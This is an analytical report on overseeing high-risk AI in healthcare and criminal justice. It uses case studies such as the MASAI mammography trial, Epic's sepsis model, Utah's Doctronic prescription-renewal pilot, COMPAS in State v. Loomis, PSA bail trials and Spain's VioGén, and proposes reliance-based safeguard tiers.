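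Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. A change doesn't count as substantial if the developer planned for it in the first assessment. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, shows how hard other changes can be to classify. In the paper's example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the developer retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness rules and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy remains stable, so the developer insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

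Ferrario's test is whether the system still has the same function, the same requirements for working properly and the same overall success in meeting them. The new fairness rules change the requirements, so this would be a new system unless the developer had planned for them. The test seems too strict if read literally, because an update that made the system more reliable would make it a new one. To choose a tier, the hospital only needs to find out whether reliance or severity has changed, not whether the system is new.

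Britain is still moving towards advance approval. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) says that under the existing approach in the UK and the EU, manufacturers must notify a certification body of significant changes to a device. This is awkward for developers who constantly adjust their models. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* reports that new UK rules would introduce formal change plans for software.

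All these rules focus on changes to the product, so they can miss a change in how people use it. A more accurate update may pass every test and still raise the switch rate, because doctors trust it more. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists AI whose "clinical influence" changes over time among the problems regulators have yet to solve. A manufacturer could add the switch rate to its plan and try each update in one hospital first. If the rate there rose above 75%, the manufacturer would hold the update back from other hospitals until they had Tier 4 safeguards.

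## Clinical decisions: from second reader to autonomous treatment

Three medical systems show what the tiers require as reliance on AI rises. In Swedish breast screening, software helps radiologists find cancers. In many US hospitals, an alert warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail within hours. In Utah, a chatbot decides whether a patient can safely continue a medicine, and the plan is for it to do so without a doctor's prior approval. An error in any of them could kill someone, so all three rate as severe, and their tiers differ only because the level of reliance differs.

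| | Breast screening | Sepsis alert | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Medium | Medium at most, where staff dismiss many alerts | Medium while a doctor approves each renewal, then high |
| Tier | 3 | 3 | 3, then 4 |
| Who can override, and how fast | The radiologist, in the days before the result goes out | Any doctor, in seconds | A doctor before issue; later the pharmacist, before handing over the medicine |
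| What the patient can contest | The result, by asking for another reading | The lack of treatment, by asking for an urgent review | The renewal or refusal, by asking for a doctor |
| Who audits | Researchers, during a trial | Researchers, after hospitals had adopted it | The state; an independent evaluation began after launch |
| What is public | Accuracy and workload | Accuracy at some hospitals | The agreement and summary results |
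| Main gap | No totals of challenges | No external audit before use | No independent audit before launch |

### A second reader in breast screening

Swedish screening normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of that work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

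The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Headlines reported this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show only that AI was not much worse. They had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the interval's upper limit of 18% was just below that.

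Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much radiologists rely on the score. A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves about 1.12, so roughly 12% of women had a second reader. Radiologists recalled only about 2% of all the women for more tests, so they must have cleared most of those with the top score, which means a high score doesn't determine the decision to recall. A low score is more worrying, because a radiologist who sees a faint shadow may ignore it if the software gives a 3, and no second radiologist will look. The trial's outcomes don't include a switch rate, which would show how often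 this happens.

A radiologist reads every mammogram and decides, so medium reliance and Tier 3 seem right. But a clinic that copies the design without recording radiologists' first readings can't rule out high reliance, so it should start in Tier 4.

Speed isn't a problem, because the radiologist can recall any woman before she gets her result. But a woman who is wrongly given the all-clear has no reason to contest it. Telling her that AI helped decide how many people read her scan, and offering another reading on request, would meet the tier's requirements but help few women. An outside auditor could do more by reviewing the earlier images after each interval cancer. The AI group had about 82 such cases, few enough to check each one for a low score or a mark that the radiologist had dismissed.

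### An alert that steers treatment for sepsis

Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sold hundreds of hospitals a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, a test by outsiders on patients the developer had not used. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

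The Michigan researchers mainly measured how often the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays flagged. Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. The study also covered only one hospital system.

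Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A second Michigan team, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, then found another problem in the original version (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). The model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It scored 0.53 when they counted only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, the usual test for a suspected infection. Much of the model's apparent skill came from data that doctors create once they suspect sepsis, so its alerts partly reflect the doctors' own suspicion and are not a fully independent second opinion.

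Doctors reject most alerts even from better systems. Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University, at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts but confirmed only 38% of those they evaluated. The switch rate for these alerts can't be higher than 38%, because some of the confirmed alerts must have matched what the clinician already thought. That rules out high reliance on the alerts at those hospitals. Without a more exact figure to decide between low and medium, the safer choice is medium, or Tier 3.

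A companion study by Roy Adams and colleagues covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. The study was not randomised, and clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, so part of the gap may have other causes. Even so, some patients probably died because clinicians rejected these alerts, whereas rejecting an alert from Epic's original model would usually have been right.

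Epic's software missed two-thirds of cases, and these misses were more dangerous than its false alarms. A doctor can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but a missed case was caught only if a doctor or nurse noticed the illness unaided. A hospital therefore needs to know whether staff have started to wait for the alert. It could measure this by comparing how quickly they treat patients the software misses with how quickly they treated similar patients before the software was installed.

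International guidelines call for antibiotics within an hour when sepsis is likely or the patient is in shock, and within three hours in less certain cases. An ordinary appeal is too slow. England has a faster route in Martha's Rule, named after a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021. Patients and families can ask at any hour for an urgent review by a critical care team that isn't treating the patient, and they don't need to know whether a doctor or a computer made the mistake.

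The Michigan study was a good external audit, but it came after hundreds of hospitals had bought the model. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes that hospitals recheck a model every year and after each update, and consider suspending it if its results drift from those at launch. Kelly assigns these checks to the hospital's own governance staff and safety officer, so Tier 3 would still require an outside auditor.

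### Utah's autonomous prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay $4 to renew a prescription through Doctronic, an AI service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms and waives some state licensing rules for twelve months. The patient proves their identity, photographs the medicine's label and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The software also checks a prescription database for a newer version. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

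The software may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The company also excluded injectable drugs, and the state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. About 190 drugs remain, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A wrong renewal of either could cause a fatal bleed.

Under the original plan, doctors would check the renewals of the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them, and those of the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on they would check 5% to 10% each month. The first list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients would average 1.3 per drug. The software could have started renewing a blood thinner by itself before any doctor had checked a renewal for one.

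The state then made it harder to reduce review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second stage, and the state must approve the move. The original list has nine groups, so they would need 2,250 prescriptions in total. State data in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) show 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, so at most two groups could have reached 250. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, and no group seems to have advanced since.

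Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious.

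The review process biased the 97% figure upward. The second doctor saw only the cases the first doubted, so a second opinion could add approvals but never remove one. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had collected, so they wouldn't know about a symptom it had failed to ask about. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

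Doctronic also reports no adverse events. With fewer than 600 renewals, even a perfect record would not rule out serious harm in about one case in 200. The company has said it can tune the system to approve more requests, which would make the early results a weaker guide to how the tuned system performs.

Utah was stricter with its next company, Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists the rate at which doctors agree with its AI as a metric but sets no pass mark. Its rates of 91% and 97% would both fail Legion's first test. That test isn't very precise, because a company that passed with doctors agreeing in 246 of 250 requests could have a true rate between about 96% and 99%.

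### Where the Utah pilot meets Tier 4 and where it falls short

As long as a doctor approves each renewal, reliance is medium, so the pilot belongs in Tier 3. Reliance becomes high in the second stage, so the pilot then needs Tier 4 safeguards.

Some of these are in place. The software hands a case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. In the second stage, pharmacists will usually be the last people able to stop a mistake before the patient takes the medicine, because the company's doctors will check only afterwards. They can stop a mistake only if they spot it, which would be easier if their screen showed the patient's answers beside the prescription.

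Patients receive notice that they are dealing with AI, can ask for a doctor at any point, and can complain to the state. But the agreement exempts the software from a rule requiring telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The company has to log every decision, but the agreement doesn't clearly give patients a right to see those logs. A patient who wants to show that the AI ignored their answer about chest pain may have trouble getting the evidence.

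The software also works without the patient's full medical history. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should require access to health records, and the slides for the medical board later listed better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

Tier 4 calls for an independent audit before launch, and Utah did not have one. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises an early assessment by the law professor Michelle Mello, who found no plans for an independent evaluation even after launch. According to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to trick the system. The office judged that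 ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The company must report complaints and agreement rates to the state every month, but the public has seen only summaries, which fall short of the detailed reporting in Tier 4.

The power to suspend the system is harder to assess. The state office can end the agreement at any time and doesn't depend on Doctronic's income, but one of its official aims is to foster innovation. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the pilot only after it started, urged the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, but the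 board still can't stop the system on its own.

An acne service that Utah approved in October shows why severity matters. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI may choose only from eight treatments that patients put on their skin, with dryness and irritation as the main side effects. This limits the risk, even though the AI may issue new prescriptions rather than just renew old ones. Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% a month. Fewer checks make sense for a cream than for a blood thinner. A severe adverse event automatically brings back full review by doctors, a safeguard that would suit every system in Tier 4.

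### What the FDA regulates

A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from the FDA's rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images, and must let the professional check the basis of its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Mammography AI analyses images, so it counts as a device. FDA guidance from 2022 also treats software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device, and in 2024 the agency authorised its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis.

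In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option makes medical sense and the software meets the other conditions. The professional using the software must still be able to check its reasoning. A doctor with forty patients might not check it, and the exemption doesn't depend on whether anyone does.

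The FDA has no separate category for autonomous systems, so companies apply for authorisation as they would for any other device. It first approved an autonomous diagnostic AI in 2018, for a diabetic eye disease. Software like Doctronic's doesn't fit the exemption because it deals directly with patients. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's agreement can't waive federal law, so the pilot depends partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

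### What a doctor risks by overriding or obeying

A doctor advised by an AI can err by rejecting a correct output or accepting a wrong one. Under English law, neither error is automatically negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision and whether that body's view withstands logical analysis. The patient must also prove that the decision caused the harm.

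Berz argues that an AI's better average results don't by themselves oblige a doctor to follow it. That duty arises only if the hospital has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge its output in the particular case. A radiologist who rejects a correct warning from an approved tool would then need a good reason, just as doctors who depart from clinical guidelines do. A radiologist who accepts a wrong output is in a stronger position if the output was plausible than if the patient's chart plainly contradicted it. A short note made at the time will help the radiologist in both cases. Berz adds that a court may draw conclusions against whoever failed to keep or disclose the relevant records, which gives hospitals their own reason to keep logs.

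Juries may be less forgiving of a doctor who misses a diagnosis after rejecting an AI's finding. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to imagine that they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with about 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had rejected the finding. The participants judged short written cases without lawyers or deliberation, but the result still gives doctors who hear of it a reason to stop rejecting AI warnings.

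Accepting an AI's warning is legally safer for a doctor than rejecting it, because a false alarm usually leads only to another scan or test. Fear of a lawsuit therefore probably makes doctors too slow to reject an AI's warnings, and does little to stop them from adding a test the AI didn't suggest. As a result, patients undergo unnecessary procedures. A hospital can reduce this fear by accepting responsibility for the tools it approves and by defending staff who record a sensible reason for overriding them.

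In Utah, each AI renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but the state agreed not to discipline doctors who only lend their names and have no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or cover claims itself. Mello had criticised Doctronic's terms of service for disclaiming liability, and the state now forbids broad disclaimers. If the named doctor faces little professional risk, the incentive to prevent errors falls mainly on the company, which also earns money from each renewal.

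### When overrides make care worse

If an AI is right more often than doctors are, letting doctors overrule it may harm patients. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. Doctors correct 30 of its 50 errors but also reject 60 of its correct answers. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, and the overrides hurt 30 more patients than they help.

If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overrides help only when

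*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that doctors correct, and *f* is the share of its correct answers that they reject. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors correct 60% of the errors, they can afford to reject about 3% of the correct answers. If the AI improves until it is wrong in 1% of cases, they can afford to reject only 0.6%. The better the AI becomes, the more selective its overseers have to be.

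Some of the evidence supports the objection. In the trials that *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors using AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms, and screening found more cancers. But MASAI did not test AI without a radiologist, so it can't show that the remaining radiologist was unnecessary.

Other evidence, however, shows the risk of deferring to AI. A hospital that acted on every alert from Epic's original sepsis model would have treated about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it. Doctors who concluded from the developer's good figures that the model was better than they were would have been wrong. An AI that is more accurate than doctors on average can also be less accurate for some groups of patients. Suppose it is right in 96% of all cases and doctors in 92%, but among people with a rare blood disorder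 the AI is right in 70% and doctors in 90%. Doctors should then overrule it more often for those patients and less often for everyone else.

The objection is convincing against a doctor who looks at the same scan as a more accurate AI and prefers a different answer. It is much weaker when the doctor knows something the AI doesn't, such as that the scan belongs to another patient or that the patient stopped taking the medicine a month ago. Hospitals could ask doctors for such a fact when they override a system with a strong local record. The request should take seconds to answer and never block an urgent decision.

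Where there is time, a disagreement between the doctor and the AI can go to a second doctor who sees neither answer. In the example, doctors disagreed with the AI 90 times. If the second doctor is right in 80% of those cases, they correct 24 of the AI's errors and overturn only 12 of its correct answers. This requires 90 extra readings and raises accuracy to 96.2%, better than the AI alone. The gain depends on the second doctor's accuracy on these difficult cases, which a hospital would have to test first. In an emergency, the doctor at the bedside should choose the option that would do less harm if wrong.

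The objection also doesn't undermine the power to suspend a whole system, because that power rests on results across many patients and doesn't require any doctor to make better predictions than the AI. Nor does it undermine a patient's right to ask for a human doctor. Patients may refuse a treatment that would probably help them, and someone in Utah who wants a doctor to review their blood thinner doesn't have to prove that the doctor will do better than the AI.

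## Court decisions: from legal research to risk scores

Courts use AI to find precedents, draft rulings and predict who will commit another crime. In a criminal case, an error in any of these can deprive someone of their liberty or leave a victim unprotected, so all three uses are rated severe. The tier then depends on how heavily the judge, or the police officer who acts on a risk score, relies on the output.

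| Use | AI reliance | Tier | Safeguard most likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research and drafting in a criminal case | Low if the judge reads the sources, medium if the draft usually stands | 2 or 3 | Notice to the parties that AI helped |
| Risk score shown to a judge at bail or sentencing | Low or medium | 3, unless records show low reliance | External audit of the score |
| Score that in practice decides protection or detention | High | 4 | Audit before launch, and a power to suspend |

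In a dispute over a parking fine, the same research tool would fall in Tier 1.

### Legal research and drafting

In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers noticed serious factual errors or invented quotations in them. Both judges later explained that a staff member had used a chatbot and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks. Anyone can look up a cited case, so this kind of mistake is fairly easy to contest. It is much harder to notice when a research tool has left out a precedent that would have helped the defendant.

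Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, describe several judicial AI tools. Germany's OLGA sorts and searches thousands of cases, and a Dutch pilot uses a language model to help judges write criminal verdicts. ADELE, a pilot for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict how a case will end but can't explain individual predictions. Brazil's INACIA gives reasons when it classifies a case as grounded in law or not, but a language model's stated reasons may be plausible without matching how it reached its answer.

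That mismatch matters less than it seems for a draft ruling, because a lawyer can check whether the legal argument is sound, wherever it came from. A bare prediction that the defendant will lose gives the lawyer no argument to challenge, yet it may still influence the judge.

### What Eric Loomis could not examine

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these results as one reason for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

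Loomis argued that he had no way to check the score. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he could see the scores and 21 questions and answers about his record, so he could have corrected a wrong number of arrests. He could not see how the software weighted the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. The two sides disagreed about how the software used his sex. A defence expert testified that judges didn't know whether the software compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

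The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the weights are secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
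- some studies suggest that the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its developer did not design it for sentencing

These warnings are a weak safeguard because they don't tell the judge how to correct the score. A judge who reads that the tool may overestimate minority offenders' risk still doesn't know whether it has overestimated this offender's risk, or by how much. In Gaudeul and colleagues' hiring and lending experiment, a warning about discrimination did not make professionals less likely to follow the AI. Loomis's report stated that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison, but the judge still cited them when ruling out probation.

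The justices had trouble understanding COMPAS too. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it works and received few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This makes reliance the legal test, but the court provided no way to measure it. The court accepted the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. That may be true, but nobody can check it. If judges wrote down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, an appeal court would have some evidence of whether the score changed the sentence.

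### How often judges follow a score

The best evidence comes from Dane County, also in Wisconsin, and concerns a more open tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. The scoring rules are public and the printout lists every input, so a defence lawyer can recalculate the result by hand. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release without payment.

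*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of first hearings, the court commissioner deciding on bail and the lawyers on both sides could see the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Commissioners departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they couldn't see it and 24.5% when they could.

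These figures imply a switch rate of about 19%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6% to 30%. Under the illustrative bands, that is probably low reliance but could be medium, so Tier 3 is the safer choice. The estimate is rough because it compares two random groups of cases, not the same decisions before and after the commissioner saw the score.

The agreement rate alone would overstate the PSA's influence on judges, because most of the agreement would have happened without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, state that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In the trial's own table, 70% is the agreement rate for judges who had not seen the PSA, and the rate for those who had is 75.5%.

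The PSA changed who had to pay bail more than how many people did. Commissioners set cash bail in about 25% of cases without it and 26% with it. In the final results, 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed a new crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues think the likely explanations are that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants and that only about 5% of people would have behaved differently depending on the bail decision. If the second explanation is right, even a perfect score could have prevented few crimes.

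A second trial took place in Utah, where judges make the first bail decision from files alone, without a hearing or a defence lawyer. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from four counties. When the PSA recommended release, judges who couldn't see it set cash bail about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who could. Counting disagreements in both directions, the switch rate was only about 10%.

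The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) was harsher than the commissioners in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges in Utah. Following it more closely would put more people at risk of detention in Dane County and fewer in Utah, so nobody can tell from the tool alone whether it favours defendants.

Judges' reliance can also fall over time. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study in which Virginia judges changed their sentencing when a risk tool was introduced but later relied on it less. Their departures from the tool were not always an improvement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these departures tended towards longer sentences for Black defendants. They also describe a study of 62 bail judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence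 against an adult, while the less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak indicator of risk.

Automation bias therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem in the American courts that researchers have studied. But these studies cover only a few tools, and their results may not hold in busier courts or with more persuasive systems.

### Spain's VioGén system

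Spanish police appear to rely much more heavily on a score. When a woman reports abuse by a partner, officers question her and enter the answers into VioGén, which rates the risk of another attack from none to extreme. The rating determines her protection, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. The legal scholar Morondo Taramundi describes the system as semi-automated.

Officers can raise the rating if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers left the rating unchanged in 95% of cases. That figure is old, and it doesn't show how often officers would have chosen the same rating themselves. But without records of what officers thought before they saw the rating, nobody can rule out high reliance, so VioGén belongs in Tier 4.

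In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a similar death. These cases can't show how often the system is wrong, and The Star reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

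An outside auditor could have measured the error rate, but the government did not give one access. From 2018, Eticas, which audits algorithms, offered to examine VioGén confidentially and free of charge. The interior ministry did not take up the offer. Eticas (2024) recounts that it therefore worked from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence, reverse-engineering the system and interviewing women whom VioGén had rated. In Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 80% of those women reported problems and only 35% knew their own rating. Women in contact with a support organisation may not be typical, but the 35% figure is worrying because a woman who doesn't know that police consider her low risk can't tell them why they are wrong.

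The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). There seems to be no newer public figure for how often officers change the rating. The person in charge of VioGén had earlier declined to disclose its exact formula to AlgorithmWatch. Tier 4 would require Spain to show the formula to an independent auditor, but not necessarily to the public, because an abuser might use it to coach a victim's answers.

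### What stops the defence from testing AI evidence

Defendants have a lawyer whose job is to challenge the evidence, which few patients or loan applicants have. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who work in US public defence about what happens when they try to challenge AI evidence. The interviews covered facial recognition, gunshot detection and software that interprets mixed DNA samples, but not risk scores. Prosecutors and judges might give a different account, but several of the obstacles the interviewees described would also apply to risk scores.

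Defense lawyers may not know that the police used AI. In some cases, police ran a suspect's image through facial recognition, showed the resulting photo to a witness and told the court only about the witness. Even when defense lawyers found out, they often could not get a hearing on the software's reliability, because prosecutors called the match an investigative lead and never offered it as evidence.

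Companies withheld code and descriptions of the software as trade secrets. One defence specialist recalled confidentiality agreements that, read literally, barred an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's permission. Other information, such as bug reports or tests in realistic conditions, did not exist. A defender could ask the police laboratory to rerun the DNA software with different assumptions, but some laboratories told the prosecution about such requests, revealing the defence's strategy.

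Independent experts were scarce because many experts worked for the software companies or the government. In one area, experts had to wait until the case was over to be paid. Time was also short, and some defendants sat in jail while their lawyers waited for documents. Jin and Salehi cite a survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours per lawyer per year. Even at that maximum, a lawyer who works 1,900 hours a year has less than 13 hours for each felony.

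When defense lawyers came close to exposing a fault in the software, prosecutors sometimes withdrew the evidence or offered a good plea deal. The lawyers had to put their clients first and accept, so the software's reliability remained untested and the next defendant's lawyer had to start again. An outside audit would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on a defendant continuing to fight a case.

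In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a draft evidence rule, Rule 707, for comment. It would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the standard that already applies to expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. Even if the judiciary goes ahead with the rule, it could not realistically take effect before December 2027.

Rule 707 would also do little about risk scores. The federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply to bail and sentencing. Wisconsin's don't apply at sentencing, which is why the court in *Loomis* did not consider whether COMPAS would be admissible at a trial. The draft rule would not cover a facial recognition match that prosecutors don't introduce at trial. State courts, which handle most criminal cases, have their own rules of evidence. A separate rule could require prosecutors to disclose every AI tool that contributed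 to an arrest, a charge or a recommended sentence.

### Why an appeal may never reach the score

Courts need extra safeguards even though convicted people can usually appeal. A higher court normally reviews whether the judge's reasons were lawful and supported by the record. Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor. Because the judge had also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, the sentence could stand even if the score was wrong.

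A faulty formula can therefore go undetected through many appeals. OxRec scores reached many Dutch courtrooms, but it was an inspectorate that discovered the swapped formulas. An appeal court that suspects a fault should refer it to an auditor even if it upholds the sentence.

### Errors in detention that nobody sees

When a court detains someone who would not have committed a crime if released, nobody finds out, and the detained person can't prove the error. The opposite error, releasing someone who then commits a crime, is visible and may be on the news.

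Suppose a court decides on bail for 1,000 defendants. It releases 700, of whom 70 commit a new crime, and detains 300, of whom 180 would have committed none if released. After one of the 70 crimes makes headlines, the court becomes stricter and detains 400 of the next 1,000 defendants, who are similar to the first group. Of the additional 100 detained, 20 would have committed a crime if released.

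| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 700 | 600 |
| Released people who commit a crime (visible) | 70 | 50 |
| People detained who would have committed none (unseen) | 180 | 260 |

The court appears to improve because it makes 20 fewer visible errors, but it also makes 80 more that go unseen. People can disagree about whether preventing crimes by 20 people justifies detaining 80 others who would not have committed any. If a court publishes only the crimes of released defendants, readers see the benefit of detention without the harm, and a developer who adjusts a score to reduce those crimes will tend to make it harsher.

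Courts that assign cases to judges at random can estimate some of the unseen errors. Suppose one judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 commit crimes, while a stricter judge with similar cases releases 600 of 1,000 and 50 commit crimes. The more lenient judge released 100 more people and 20 more committed crimes, so about 80 of those 100 did not need to be in jail. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences like these in a study of New York bail decisions. The method can't directly show whether defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains would have committed crimes if released.

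### Brazil's court rules and the EU's

In March 2025 Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the judiciary, adopted Resolution 615 to regulate AI in the courts. The resolution sorts court AI into high and low risk and bans some uses. Courts may not use systems that rule out human review, or justify a judge's decision with systems that predict crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour. Tools that weigh evidence or apply the law to the facts of a case are high-risk and need regular audits and monitoring. Software that helps to draft a ruling is low-risk if the judge reviews and finalises the text.

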